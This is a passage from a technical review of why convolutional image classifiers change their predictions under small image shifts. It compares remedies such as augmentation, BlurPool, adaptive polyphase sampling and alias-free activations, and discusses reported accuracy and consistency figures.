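Azulay and Weiss and Chaman and Dokmanić conclude that augmentation does not teach general invariance. Gunasekar, however, finds near-perfect robustness, and Biscione and Bowers find transfer to new objects. Most of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

Gunasekar compares the average accuracy at different positions, but accuracy can stay almost constant while individual answers change, as in the test of Qwen3-VL-2B. The augmented ResNet-18 had error rates of 4.0% at its best position and 4.4% at its worst. The share of answers that differed between these two positions could be anywhere from about 0.3%, if the network gave the same wrong answers on the same images, to 8.4%, if it made its errors on entirely different images. Other researchers measured flip rates of 2 to 3% for augmented networks on CIFAR-10, well inside this range.

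This happened with Zhang's augmented VGG. It gave different labels to 3.4% of the pairs of shifted copies, although it looks completely robust by Gunasekar's measure, with an accuracy of 93.4% on unshifted images and 93.8% on shifted ones.

The size of the shift also matters. The smallest shift in the enlarged CIFAR images is 4.7 input pixels, and enlargement leaves little detail as fine as the input grid. The one-pixel tests on ImageNet use much sharper images. Biscione and Bowers also tested large displacements. Their average for new items was 0.83 rather than 1, so answers may still have changed at some positions.

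Another explanation, from Gunasekar, is that earlier researchers padded or resized their test images but not their training images, so networks were tested on an unfamiliar format as well as a shift. This is a fair objection to the blank-frame tests, but not to the crop test or to the tests of Zhang's augmented networks, which were trained on circularly shifted images.

Augmentation therefore teaches networks to recognise objects at many positions, including positions and objects that were absent from training. It is much less successful at making the answer for each image independent of the exact pixel alignment. This may not matter to someone who labels a large photo collection once and cares only about average accuracy, but tracking an object through a video requires answers that agree from frame to frame.

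### Training on the worst of several copies

One way to get more out of augmentation is to choose the training copies less randomly. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, drew ten random combinations of a shift and a rotation for each training image, ran the network on all ten copies, and updated the weights using only the copy with the highest loss. The loss for an image is then

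maximum over the ten copies of −log p(yᵢ | copy).

With two copies instead of ten, this loss distinguishes the two networks in the otter example. The loss on the worse copy is 0.51 for the network that gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, and 0.28 for the network that gives 0.755 twice. A network can lower the maximum only by improving its prediction at the worst position, and as the maximum falls, the loss can vary less between positions.

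Engstrom and colleagues chose random sampling because following the gradient worked poorly. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest. But the loss has many peaks as shift and rotation vary, and the gradient often leads to a low one. Against a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gradient method reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 63.1%, while trying every combination on a grid reduced it to 31.4%. Evaluating ten copies for each update makes training take about six times as long.

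The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet in per cent. The shifts went up to 24 pixels and the rotations up to 30 degrees. Under "Worst", an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every point of the grid.

| Training | Unchanged image | Random shift | Worst shift | Worst shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 70.8 | 66.8 | 45.2 | 16.5 |
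| Standard random crops | 76.0 | 73.2 | 60.4 | 31.4 |
| Random shifts and rotations | 66.0 | 70.3 | 45.7 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 76.1 | 74.4 | 61.2 | 52.8 |

Worst-of-ten training raised accuracy from 31.4% to 52.8%, but almost all of that gain came from rotations. For shifts alone, accuracy at the worst position rose only from 60.4% to 61.2%. Standard crops had already raised it from 45.2% to 60.4%. Standard training includes many crops but hardly any rotated photographs, so the network had more left to learn about rotations.

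On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to three pixels, the method did more for shifts alone. Accuracy at the worst shift was 46.1% after training without random crops, 66.2% with random crops, 79.0% with random shifts and rotations, and 83.0% with worst-of-ten training.

On ImageNet, the network trained on random shifts and rotations was, surprisingly, less accurate on unchanged photographs (66.0%) than on randomly shifted ones (70.3%). The low score may have more to do with that particular training run than with random augmentation in general. Worst-of-ten training also used transformed images, which have black strips at the edges, but the network did not learn only those images and lose accuracy on unchanged ones.

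The results also depend on how the image is framed. In a further test, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the images with black during both training and testing, so that shifts never cut anything off. ImageNet accuracy at the worst shift was then 8.9% for training without random crops, 28.0% with them, and 45.3% with random shifts and rotations. The additional augmentation clearly helped here, and lost image content cannot explain the remaining failures.

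These figures are accuracies, so they do not directly measure flip rates. The grid is also coarse, with five values along each axis, spaced 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. A network that classifies an image correctly at all 25 grid positions could still misclassify it at a position between them.

### Penalising disagreement

A more direct remedy is to add the missing comparison to the loss. A consistency loss takes two shifted copies of an image and penalises the difference between their outputs:

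L_total = L + λ · average over i, Δ₁ and Δ₂ of D(p(T(xᵢ, Δ₁)), p(T(xᵢ, Δ₂))).

Here p(x) is the full list of class probabilities for image x, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the otter example, D might be the squared difference between the two probabilities for "otter". D would then be (0.95 − 0.60)² ≈ 0.12 for the network whose output changes with the shift and 0 for the one whose output stays the same, so training would favour the second even though the label loss is the same.

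The penalty needs no labels, so it can be used to train on any collection of images. This could help with the small, distant or cluttered objects that are rare in ImageNet and had the highest flip rates in the typicality study. Training on such images would also apply the penalty to patterns that ordinary augmentation does not directly affect.

A network could reduce the penalty to zero by giving the same output for every image. The label term prevents this, but the two terms can still conflict. The penalty hardly changes the network if λ is very small, but a very large λ may stop the network from using fine details that distinguish similar classes, because responses to those details vary most under small shifts.

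The label can also change when the penalty is small. Suppose a network with two classes gives "otter" a probability of 0.51 for one copy and 0.49 for the other. The squared difference is only 0.0004, but the label changes. Reducing D therefore prevents large jumps in probability more reliably than it prevents label changes when the two classes are almost equally probable. A low penalty on the training images does not guarantee agreement on new ones, because the penalty, like the label loss, is an average over the training images.

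DINOv2 gives a rough idea of what to expect from a penalty on small shifts. Its training includes a term that rewards matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, yet a random one-pixel shift still changed its label in 2.4% of cases. However, the crops differ greatly in size and position, so the term does not specifically target one-pixel shifts, and the classifier that Shifman and Weiss used to obtain labels adds near-ties between labels. Isolating the effect of a penalty on small shifts requires training two networks that differ only in that penalty and comparing their flip rates on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

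## Retraining with anti-aliased or denser downsampling

Augmentation and consistency penalties leave a network's downsampling layers unchanged. Another approach is to change those layers so that a one-pixel shift disturbs the feature maps less, and then retrain the network. The best-known such change is BlurPool, which Zhang introduced in 2019.

### BlurPool step by step

BlurPool combines blurring and max-pooling, which engineers had long treated as rival ways to shrink a feature map. Max-pooling takes a maximum at every position and then subsamples, and Zhang inserts a blur between these two steps. The table applies this to the row of eight numbers from the mathematical analysis, treating the first and last numbers as neighbours. The blur replaces each value with the sum of ¼ of its left neighbour, ½ of itself and ¼ of its right neighbour.

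| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Maximum at every position | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 |
| Even positions (original image) | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Odd positions (shifted image) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

With the blur, global average pooling gives 3/4 both before and after the shift, instead of 1/2 before and 1 after. The means agree because the weights 1, 2, 1 cancel the alternating part of the row (1 − 2 + 1 = 0). The individual values still differ, so a later ReLU can make the means differ again, as in the impulse example.

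Zhang modifies strided convolution in the same way. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, then blurs and subsamples. Average pooling is already a weak blur with weights 1, 1, so he replaces it with a stronger one. His other filters have weights 1, 2, 1 and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, divided by their sum. For images, he applies the weights along both axes.

The blur has to come directly before the subsampling, because taking a maximum can create new sharp edges that an earlier blur cannot remove. When Zhang blurred before the maximum instead, using a seven-weight filter on CIFAR-10, consistency fell from 98.8% to 98.6% and accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6%.

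Zhang also tried letting training adjust the filter weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency fell from 98.0% to 97.5% for three-weight filters and from 98.4% to 97.3% for five-weight filters. This fits the analysis of the training loss, which does not directly reward agreement between shifted copies of an image.

BlurPool adds little running time when it replaces max-pooling. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10 images, computing the maximum at every position added 3.0% to the running time, and the largest blur added another 9.3%. When BlurPool replaces strided convolution, the network has to compute the convolution at four times as many positions, so Zhang left the first strided convolution in his ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet models without a blur.

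### Results on ImageNet

Zhang retrained nine ImageNet classifiers with each of the three filters, using standard training schedules. He measured consistency on pairs of shifted crops. The table gives percentages for ResNet-50.

| Blur weights | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.16 | 89.20 |
| 1, 1 | 76.81 | 89.96 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 76.83 | 90.91 |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 77.04 | 91.31 |

Consistency rose by 0.8 to 2.1 points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Both also rose with every filter in the other eight networks. Zhang had not expected accuracy to rise, since a blur discards information. He suggests that the blur acts as regularization, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely.

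For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the strongest filter reduced disagreement between two crops from 10.8% to 8.7%, about a fifth. On CIFAR-10, the same filter removed more than half of the disagreement that remained after training with shifted copies. The CIFAR-10 tests excluded border effects, but the ImageNet tests, which shifted the crop, did not. ResNet-50's first stride also still aliases.

Zhang also tested the retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-P, a collection of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. Averaged over ten kinds of change, including noise, snow and rotation, the predicted label changed between neighbouring frames 7.9% of the time without a blur and 6.9% with the strongest blur. For translation alone, the rate fell 22%, from 4.86% to 3.78%.

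### Small pictures and unusual photographs

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's retrained networks, using the versions with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. In the blank-frame test, with pictures of an unfamiliar size, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. The improvement was modest, since the ordinary PyTorch versions of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 had changed the label for 18 to 20% of the images in the black-frame test.

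In the crop test, stability again depended on how typical the photograph was. The retrained networks were stable on photographs that resembled the training set, but a shift changed the label of the least typical photographs up to 20% of the time. Azulay and Weiss call anti-aliasing a partial solution at best because the nonlinearities can restore the fine detail that a blur removes.

*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021) reports similar figures from a repeat of the black-frame test. With BlurPool, the flip rate fell from 16.1% to 16.0% for VGG16, from 19.8% to 13.9% for ResNet-101, and from 17.7% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121.

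The first strided convolution in ResNet and DenseNet is not blurred, which could also explain the flips that remain in these networks. A one-pixel shift changes which positions this layer keeps, and the later blurs act only on its output. But VGG16 has no strided convolutions, so BlurPool can be applied to all five of its downsampling steps, yet it improved least. VGG16's position-dependent fully connected layers may be part of the reason.

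### Blur and lost detail

A filter for a stride of 2 should remove every wave that repeats in fewer than four pixels and leave longer waves unchanged. Short filters do this only roughly. The next table shows how much of two waves these filters keep, calculated from their weights. The two waves look identical after subsampling and are the same ones used in the mathematical analysis.

| Blur weights | Wave repeating every 3 pixels | Wave repeating every 6 pixels |
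|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 6% | 56% |
| Ideal filter | 0% | 100% |

The strongest of these short filters removes most of the fast wave, but also nearly half of the slow one, which the smaller map could have represented. This loss matters most when a network has to produce detail. Zhang trained a network to draw building facades from label maps that mark the walls, windows and doors. Without a blur, the number of bars in one window alternated between two and one as the label map moved sideways. With a blur using the weights 1, 2, 1, the pattern stayed the same. Stronger filters made the drawings even more stable, but visibly less detailed.

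A network can apply the ideal filter in the last row if it works with frequencies instead of pixels. *Frequency Pooling* (Zhang, 2021, not the Zhang who invented BlurPool) uses a Fourier transform to split each feature map into waves, deletes those above the new Nyquist limit, and converts the rest back into a smaller map. Of all downsampling methods that do not alias, this one keeps the most information, meaning that enlarging the small map gives the closest match to the original.

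The paper proves that one such layer is equivariant to circular shifts if one compares the enlarged outputs. The proof does not extend to networks with two or more of these layers, because the ReLUs between them are not equivariant to half-pixel shifts.

In tests on 200 ImageNet classes, with diagonal shifts of up to 63 pixels, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a consistency of 80.2%. BlurPool raised this to 82.3% and frequency pooling to 82.6%. A Fourier transform treats a feature map as if its opposite edges were joined, so frequency pooling should benefit from circular padding. With circular padding, consistency was 91.0% for frequency pooling, 88.0% for the ordinary network and 87.8% for BlurPool. It is unclear why BlurPool didn't help here, since it helped a great deal in the CIFAR-10 tests, which also used circular padding.

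*Frequency Pooling* also tests a layer that deletes more frequencies than it needs to. The ordinary setting keeps 50% of the frequencies, which is all that a map of half the width can hold. This already removes the waves that would alias, so further blurring only removes detail. When ResNet-18 kept only 25% of the frequencies, its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, fell from 73.9% to 62.6%, while consistency stayed at about 57%.

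### Filters that adapt to content or depth

BlurPool applies the same blur to the outline of an animal and to the grass behind it. In 2020, Zou and colleagues proposed a layer that uses a separate, content-adaptive filter for each location, so it can blur strongly where fine detail would alias and preserve detail elsewhere.

Hossain and colleagues compared the content-adaptive filters with BlurPool on ImageNet, using random diagonal shifts of 1 to 64 pixels. With ResNet-101, the filters had higher accuracy (79.3% against 77.4%) and consistency (92.2% against 91.3%). With DenseNet-121, their consistency was 88.9%, hardly above the ordinary network's 88.8% and below BlurPool's 90.4%. Hossain and colleagues developed a competing method, so this comparison is not impartial. They also reported that the filters lengthened each pass through the training data from 16.3 to 24.9 minutes.

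The competing method comes from Hossain and colleagues, who measured the frequencies in three networks and found more fine detail in the deeper feature maps. They therefore make each downsampling step blur more strongly than the one before, using a bell-shaped 3 × 3 filter whose width the network learns within that constraint.

They also replace ReLU with a function that levels off. With a learned threshold α, it is

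F(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0,

F(x) = x for 0 < x < α,

F(x) = α + α · sin(ln(x/α)) for x between α and about 4.8α,

F(x) = 2α for larger x.

With α = 9, an input of 3 stays 3, an input of 10 becomes 9.95, and every input above about 43.3 becomes 18. The function treats each value separately and does not average neighbours, so it is not a spatial blur, although Hossain and colleagues describe it as a built-in low-pass filter. Below α it is identical to ReLU. In Azulay and Weiss's impulse example, the only value that remains after the threshold is 1, and α starts at 6 in training, so the new function would give the same unequal sums, 0 and 1.

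In the experiments, however, the combination outperformed the other methods. The table gives percentages, and the flip rates come from the black-frame test.

| Network and method | Accuracy | Consistency, diagonal shifts | Flip rate, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary | 71.7 | 88.5 | 16.1 |
| VGG16, BlurPool | 72.3 | 90.1 | 16.0 |
| VGG16, depth-adaptive blur and new activation | 73.9 | 91.9 | 12.5 |
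| ResNet-101, ordinary | 77.4 | 90.0 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-101, BlurPool | 77.4 | 91.3 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101, depth-adaptive blur and new activation | 81.5 | 94.1 | 8.6 |

Hossain and colleagues also tested the blur and the new activation separately. With ResNet-101 and diagonal shifts, depth-adaptive blur with an ordinary ReLU had a consistency of 91.2%, and adding the new activation raised it to 94.1%. The new activation without a blur gave 89.1%, almost the same as the unmodified network. This would be expected if the activation mainly preserved the effect of the blur. But in the black-frame test, the activation alone reduced the flip rate from 20.8% to 10.8%, more than the blur alone did, and Hossain and colleagues do not explain the difference.

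The unmodified ResNet-101 scores exactly one point lower in all four columns of this comparison than in the main one, which looks like a copying error. The four-point gain in ImageNet accuracy is several times what BlurPool achieved, so it would need independent confirmation.

In the same series of experiments, widening the depth-adaptive blur from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, with an ordinary ReLU, lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.0% and consistency from 91.2% to 85.2%. Hossain and colleagues point out that the last map to be downsampled measures only 14 × 14, so a 7 × 7 filter spreads each feature across half its width. In Zhang's CIFAR-10 tests, however, the filter with seven weights gave the highest consistency. Zero padding may contribute to this conflict, because a wide blur mixes more artificial zeros into the map, whereas Zhang used circular padding.

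### Removing the stride

A network that never subsamples does not need a blur. For example, the prediction of Azulay and Weiss's small CIFAR-10 network, which used a stride of 1 throughout, never changed in the blank-frame test. That test used whole-pixel shifts that kept the whole object in the frame, so it does not cover half-pixel shifts or crops.

The drawback of removing strides is the extra computation. A stride of 2 keeps a quarter of the positions, so removing it quadruples the computation in every later layer. According to Zhang, removing the strides from a VGG network with a stride of 2 after each block of convolutions multiplies the computation by 4 in the second block, 16 in the third, 64 in the fourth and 256 in the fifth.

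Memory grows in the same way. ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 values for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Without any stride, each map would have 224 × 224 values, and this layer alone would hold about 103 million numbers per image, or 411 megabytes at four bytes each.

Removing strides also makes a 3 × 3 filter cover a much smaller part of the image, because the map it is applied to is full-size instead of having shrunk several times. Dilated convolution solves this by spreading the filter's weights apart. If a layer loses its stride of 2, the next filter reads every second value instead of adjacent ones. Azulay and Weiss show that the dilated network then computes everything the original did, plus the values at the positions the original skipped. Dilation adds no weights, but the filters must still be applied at all of these positions.

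Azulay and Weiss consider a network without subsampling feasible for small images but not for larger ones. A designer can instead remove only some of the strides, or blur before those that remain.

### What retraining shows about the cause

Zhang's experiments come close to isolating the effect of downsampling because, apart from the blur, each retrained network has the same layers, number of trainable weights and training images as the ordinary one. Stronger blur filters also produced larger gains in ResNet-50, which is further evidence that the blur was responsible.

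Blurring might reduce flips in ways other than preventing aliasing. The blurred networks were more accurate, and a more accurate classifier often has wider margins between its top two classes. But margins are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Adding the strongest blur to ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 0.9 points and consistency by 2.1, whereas going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised accuracy by 1.2 points and consistency by 0.6.

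The blur could also make a network less responsive to small changes in general. In the ImageNet-P test, it reduced flips caused by noise by about 12%, although noise does not move the picture. It reduced flips caused by translation by 22%, the largest reduction among the ten perturbations. Rotation and changes of scale, which also move content across the sampling grid, came next at about 17%. General smoothing therefore accounts for part of the benefit, but the larger reductions for movement suggest that reduced aliasing contributes too.

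Reducing aliasing reduced the sensitivity to shifts, and removing all subsampling from a small network eliminated its sensitivity to whole-pixel shifts. Aliasing is therefore a cause of the flips, not just a correlate. For large ImageNet networks, the experiments do not show how much of the remaining sensitivity comes from strides without a blur, from detail that ReLU restores, or from image borders.

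### Averaging the feature maps of VGG

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute VGG's sensitivity mainly to its fully connected layers. In their 2026 paper, they tested a different remedy that keeps the convolutional part of a pretrained VGG-16, including its five max-pooling layers, and changes how the classifier uses the feature maps.

The baseline connects every value in the last feature maps to every class. The "Final" version first averages each of these maps, which leaves 512 means. The "Multi" version averages the maps after every pooling layer and passes all the means to the classifier. The "Flat" version combines the same means with all the values in the last maps.

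They trained and tested on 160 ImageNet classes. They shifted each photograph circularly by tiling it into a mosaic, moving the mosaic by up to 50 pixels in each direction and cutting out a piece of the original size. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a centred photograph.

| Version | Trained weights | Mean accuracy (%) | Loss from shifts (points) |
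|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,243,040 | 64 | 9 |
| Final | 82,080 | 66.4 | 6 |
| Multi | 235,680 | 63.6 | 5 |
| Flat | 5,478,560 | 67 | 9 |

Averaging helps with large shifts. The Flat version, a control that receives the same means as Multi but can also use position, loses as much accuracy as the baseline.

Several of the paper's broader claims do not follow from these results. The abstract reports an accuracy of 66.4% together with a loss of 0.05 (5 points), but no single version achieved both. The 98% reduction in parameters applies only to the weights that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues trained. The whole network shrank by 26% compared with their baseline. They also report a 90% reduction, but this is relative to the original VGG-16, which has much larger fully connected layers.

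They also describe the modified network as translation-invariant "by construction", but their experiments contradict this. On images of handwritten digits, accuracy rose and fell as the digit moved, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the pooling size. They correctly attribute this to aliasing, which averaging at the end cannot undo.

Fully connected layers cannot be the main cause of sensitivity in CNNs generally. Averaging the final feature maps removed only a third to just under half of the loss. ResNet50's original design already includes this averaging, yet in Azulay and Weiss's crop test, its PyTorch version changed its label 6.1% of the time, compared with 6.2% for VGG16.

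The claim that such changes work better than augmentation is also untested, since the comparison includes no version trained with additional shifts. Because the paper reports average accuracy at each position, it does not show how often individual answers changed.

### Sampling relative to the strongest response

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) replaces the pooling layers. The new layer finds the largest value in a feature map and measures all positions from there. In the row 2, 9, 4, 1, starting at the largest value and wrapping around at the end gives 9, 4, 1, 2. A circular shift by one position changes the row to 1, 2, 9, 4, but starting at the 9 still gives 9, 4, 1, 2.

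The layer then computes weighted sums of the map's values, known as moments. The weights follow Gaussian-Hermite functions, which are waves that fade with distance from the centre. The first functions are broad, and later ones oscillate faster. To shrink a map from M × M to N × N values, the layer keeps the moments for the first N functions in each direction and reconstructs a smaller map from them. Leaving out the faster functions blurs the map.

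Singh and colleagues prove that the output does not change under any circular shift by whole pixels. One such layer would make a network invariant to these shifts, as long as everything before it is equivariant to them, because all later layers would receive identical input. In the proof, Singh and colleagues assume that the largest value occurs only once. They found no ties in their experiments and suggest comparing larger neighbourhoods if one occurs.

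The abstract claims invariance to "arbitrary spatial shifts", but the proof covers less. When a camera turns, the strongest response may leave the picture, or a stronger one may enter at the edge, and the layer then measures every position from a different point. A half-pixel shift changes the values and can move the maximum to a neighbouring pixel. The paper criticises older methods that measure positions from an image's centre of mass for failing near the borders, but its own proof avoids that problem by treating opposite edges of the image as joined.

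On CIFAR-10, four ResNets with the new layer had a consistency of 100%, the same as with adaptive sampling. The table compares accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | Ordinary | BlurPool | Adaptive sampling | Gaussian-Hermite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.96 | 94.28 | 94.48 | 95.54 |
| ResNet-20 | 89.76 | 91.56 | 91.75 | 91.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.05 | 94.12 | 94.07 | 94.40 |
| ResNet-56 | 91.40 | 92.98 | 92.93 | 93.13 |

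Only the advantage for ResNet-18 is large, and another comparison in the paper gives 95.02% for the same network and method. The figures for the ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 match those of Chaman and Dokmanić to two decimal places, so Singh and colleagues may have copied them instead of training these networks again. In that case, differences in training could explain part of the gain.

Singh and colleagues tested only small images, of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels, and report no results on ImageNet. In a timing test, the new layer took 2.71 milliseconds, compared with 0.27 for max-pooling, 0.41 for BlurPool and 2.56 for adaptive sampling. They name the amount of computation needed for large feature maps as the method's main limitation.

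## Architectures with proven shift invariance, and tests outside their assumptions

Adaptive polyphase sampling matched the Gaussian-Hermite layer's perfect consistency on CIFAR-10 with a simpler method. An ordinary layer with a stride of 2 always keeps the same grid positions, so after a one-pixel shift it keeps a different polyphase component and discards the values it kept before. Chaman and Dokmanić therefore made the layer choose by content, keeping the component with the largest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values).

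### A grid that follows the content

The table shows this applied to a row of eight numbers. Positions are numbered from 0, and pixels shifted off the right end re-enter on the left.

| | Original | Shifted by one | Shifted by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, 1, 0, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, 1 |
| Even positions (squares add up to) | 3, 0, 2, 0 (13) | 2, 1, 4, 1 (22) | 0, 3, 0, 2 (13) |
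| Odd positions (squares add up to) | 1, 4, 1, 2 (22) | 3, 0, 2, 0 (13) | 2, 1, 4, 1 (22) |
| Adaptive sampling keeps | 1, 4, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 4, 1 |
| Mean, ordinary stride | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Mean, adaptive sampling | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three lists that adaptive sampling keeps are the same list, apart from a circular shift. To see that this holds for any row x with an even number of values, write e(n) = x(2n) for the values at even positions and o(n) = x(2n + 1) for those at odd positions. A one-pixel shift gives the row x′(n) = x(n − 1), whose components are

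e′(n) = x(2n − 1) = o(n − 1)

o′(n) = x(2n) = e(n).

Shifting the row by one pixel swaps its two components and moves one of them circularly by a step. The circular move doesn't change that component's norm, so the same component has the larger norm before and after the shift. This also holds for longer shifts, because they are repeated one-pixel shifts.

Convolutions with circular padding are equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, and so are functions that act on each value separately. When the input shifts, adaptive sampling returns the same smaller map, possibly shifted. Every layer therefore receives the same input apart from a shift. Global average pooling removes this shift, so the classifier computes identical scores.

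ReLU doesn't break the shift invariance of adaptive sampling, which keeps the same values before and after a shift, whereas a blur only makes the kept values similar. For example, ReLU(x − 2) turns 1, 4, 1, 2 into 0, 2, 0, 0 and the shifted sequence 2, 1, 4, 1 into 0, 0, 2, 0, which has the same sum. Adaptive sampling doesn't blur, so its output still contains aliasing, but the aliasing is the same however the image is shifted.

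An image has s² components at a stride of s, so it has four at a stride of 2. All the feature maps in a layer must use the same grid. If the grid were chosen separately for each map, a shift could move one map by a step and leave another in place, and the next layer's filters would combine features that no longer line up. The layer therefore compares norms computed over all maps together. In ResNets, the shortcut connections that skip some layers reuse the grid chosen on the main path.

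### Results, ties and odd sizes

Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet without random shifts and tested it with circular shifts of up to 32 pixels. The figures are percentages.

| Downsampling | Consistency | Accuracy, unshifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 64.9 |
| Blur, five weights | 87.9 | 66.9 |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 67.1 |
| Adaptive sampling with a two-weight blur | 100 | 67.6 |

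The perfect consistency follows from the proof and doesn't depend on training. On CIFAR-10, the network was already fully consistent before training, when its weights were still random. The 2.2-point gain in accuracy is less certain, because the ordinary network was trained without translation augmentation. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, ordinary networks trained with augmentation were as accurate as the shift-invariant network.

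The proof requires only that the selection rule depend on the values in a component and not on its place in the list, so the rule doesn't have to use energy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, choosing the component with the largest sum of absolute values, the largest single value or the smallest norm gave accuracies between 93.9% and 94.1%, averaged over nine training runs each. Consistency was 100% in every case.

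The rule fails when two components tie. The row 5, 3, 0, 4 has the components 5, 0 and 3, 4, and the squares in each sum to 25. If the layer breaks ties by choosing the even positions, counting from zero, it keeps 5, 0, with a mean of 2.5. After a one-pixel shift the row is 4, 5, 3, 0, and the layer keeps 4, 3, with a mean of 3.5. On ImageNet, ties changed the result for 2 of 50,000 images when the network combined adaptive sampling with a three-weight blur, and for 10 with a five-weight blur. Comparing the sum of two different norms would make ties even rarer. In the example, adding the largest value to the norm favours 5, 0 both before and after the shift.

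The proof also fails for feature maps of odd size. In a row of five values a, b, c, d, e, counting from zero, the even positions hold a, c, e and the odd positions hold b, d. After a circular shift the row is e, a, b, c, d, and the even positions hold e, b, d, which matches neither of the original sets. When Chaman and Dokmanić cropped CIFAR-10 images to 30 × 30 pixels, which leads to a 15 × 15 map inside the network, the consistency of adaptive sampling fell to 98.1%. The usual ImageNet size of 224 can be halved five times, and only the last map, at 7 × 7, has an odd size.

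*Learnable Polyphase Sampling*, from 2022, replaces the norm with a score that a small subnetwork learns to compute for each component. The subnetwork uses the same weights for all components, and its result doesn't change when a component shifts, so the earlier proof still applies. Adaptive sampling is the special case in which the score is the norm. Choosing the component with the highest score passes no gradient back to the subnetwork, so during training the layer weights the components by their scores instead of choosing one.

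The same work adds an upsampling layer for networks that must label every pixel. It puts values back on the grid positions the downsampling layer took them from, so the labels move with the image. For classification, the gain over the fixed rule is small. Shifman and Weiss list ImageNet accuracies for ResNet-18 of 69.1% with learned selection and 67.6% with adaptive sampling. They took both figures from the original papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

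### Activations that do not alias

Adaptive sampling gives no guarantee for a half-pixel shift. Interpolation replaces every value in the row, so neither component of the shifted row matches a component of the original. Michaeli and colleagues instead removed the aliasing itself, including the part that nonlinearities create.

They replace the usual activation with a polynomial, because a polynomial widens a signal's range of frequencies by a known amount. Multiplying two waves gives

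cos(a) · cos(b) = ½ cos(a − b) + ½ cos(a + b),

so the square of a signal contains frequencies up to twice its highest one, and a polynomial of degree d contains frequencies up to d times the highest. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, which produces waves of unlimited frequency. No finite grid can hold them all.

Knowing the new range is useful only if the grid can represent it. The next table starts with a wave that originally repeated every six pixels and, after a stride of 2, repeats every three. In the right column, the original image has moved by one pixel, which is half a pixel on the smaller grid.

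| Step | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 1, −½, −½ | ½, ½, −1 |
| Squared directly | 1, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, 1 |
| Row upsampled by 2 | 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½ | ½, 1, ½, −½, −1, −½ |
| Squared after upsampling | 1, ¼, ¼, 1, ¼, ¼ | ¼, 1, ¼, ¼, 1, ¼ |
| Low-pass filter | ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| Every second value | ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½ |

The true square of this wave is a constant ½ plus a wave that repeats every 1.5 pixels, which is too fast for the grid to represent. Squaring the row directly turns this fast wave into a false slow one. When the input moves half a pixel to the right, the false wave moves a whole pixel to the left. Upsampling first gives the fast wave enough samples, so the filter can remove it and leave only the constant, which fits the original grid. Both columns then end with the same values, because shifting a constant doesn't change it.

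For a polynomial of degree d, upsampling by a factor of (d + 1)/2 is enough, so a square needs a factor of 1.5. The squared signal then has some frequencies slightly too high for the finer grid, but they alias only onto frequencies that the filter removes. Each layer therefore commutes with shifts of any distance in the continuous signal that a feature map represents, so the guarantee covers fractional as well as whole-pixel shifts.

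A polynomial without the upsampling would not guarantee shift invariance. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that any whole-number power preserves the sum of a row under such a shift, provided an ideal filter is applied before the stride. The theorem holds for squares but fails for cubes, as the two rows in the table show. The cubes of 1, −½ and −½ add up to ¾, while those of ½, ½ and −1 add up to −¾. The proof does not account for the aliasing that cubing itself produces.

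### An alias-free network on ImageNet

Michaeli and colleagues built their network from ConvNeXt-T, using circular padding, and trained a new version after each change. The activation is a degree-2 polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with coefficients learned separately for each feature map. The last two columns give consistency under circular shifts, in per cent.

| Version | Accuracy | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
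|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 |
| Polynomial activation | 81.8 | 95.1 | 92.7 |
| Also an ideal filter before each stride | 79.0 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Also an activation before the first filter | 81.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Also normalization without aliasing | 80.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
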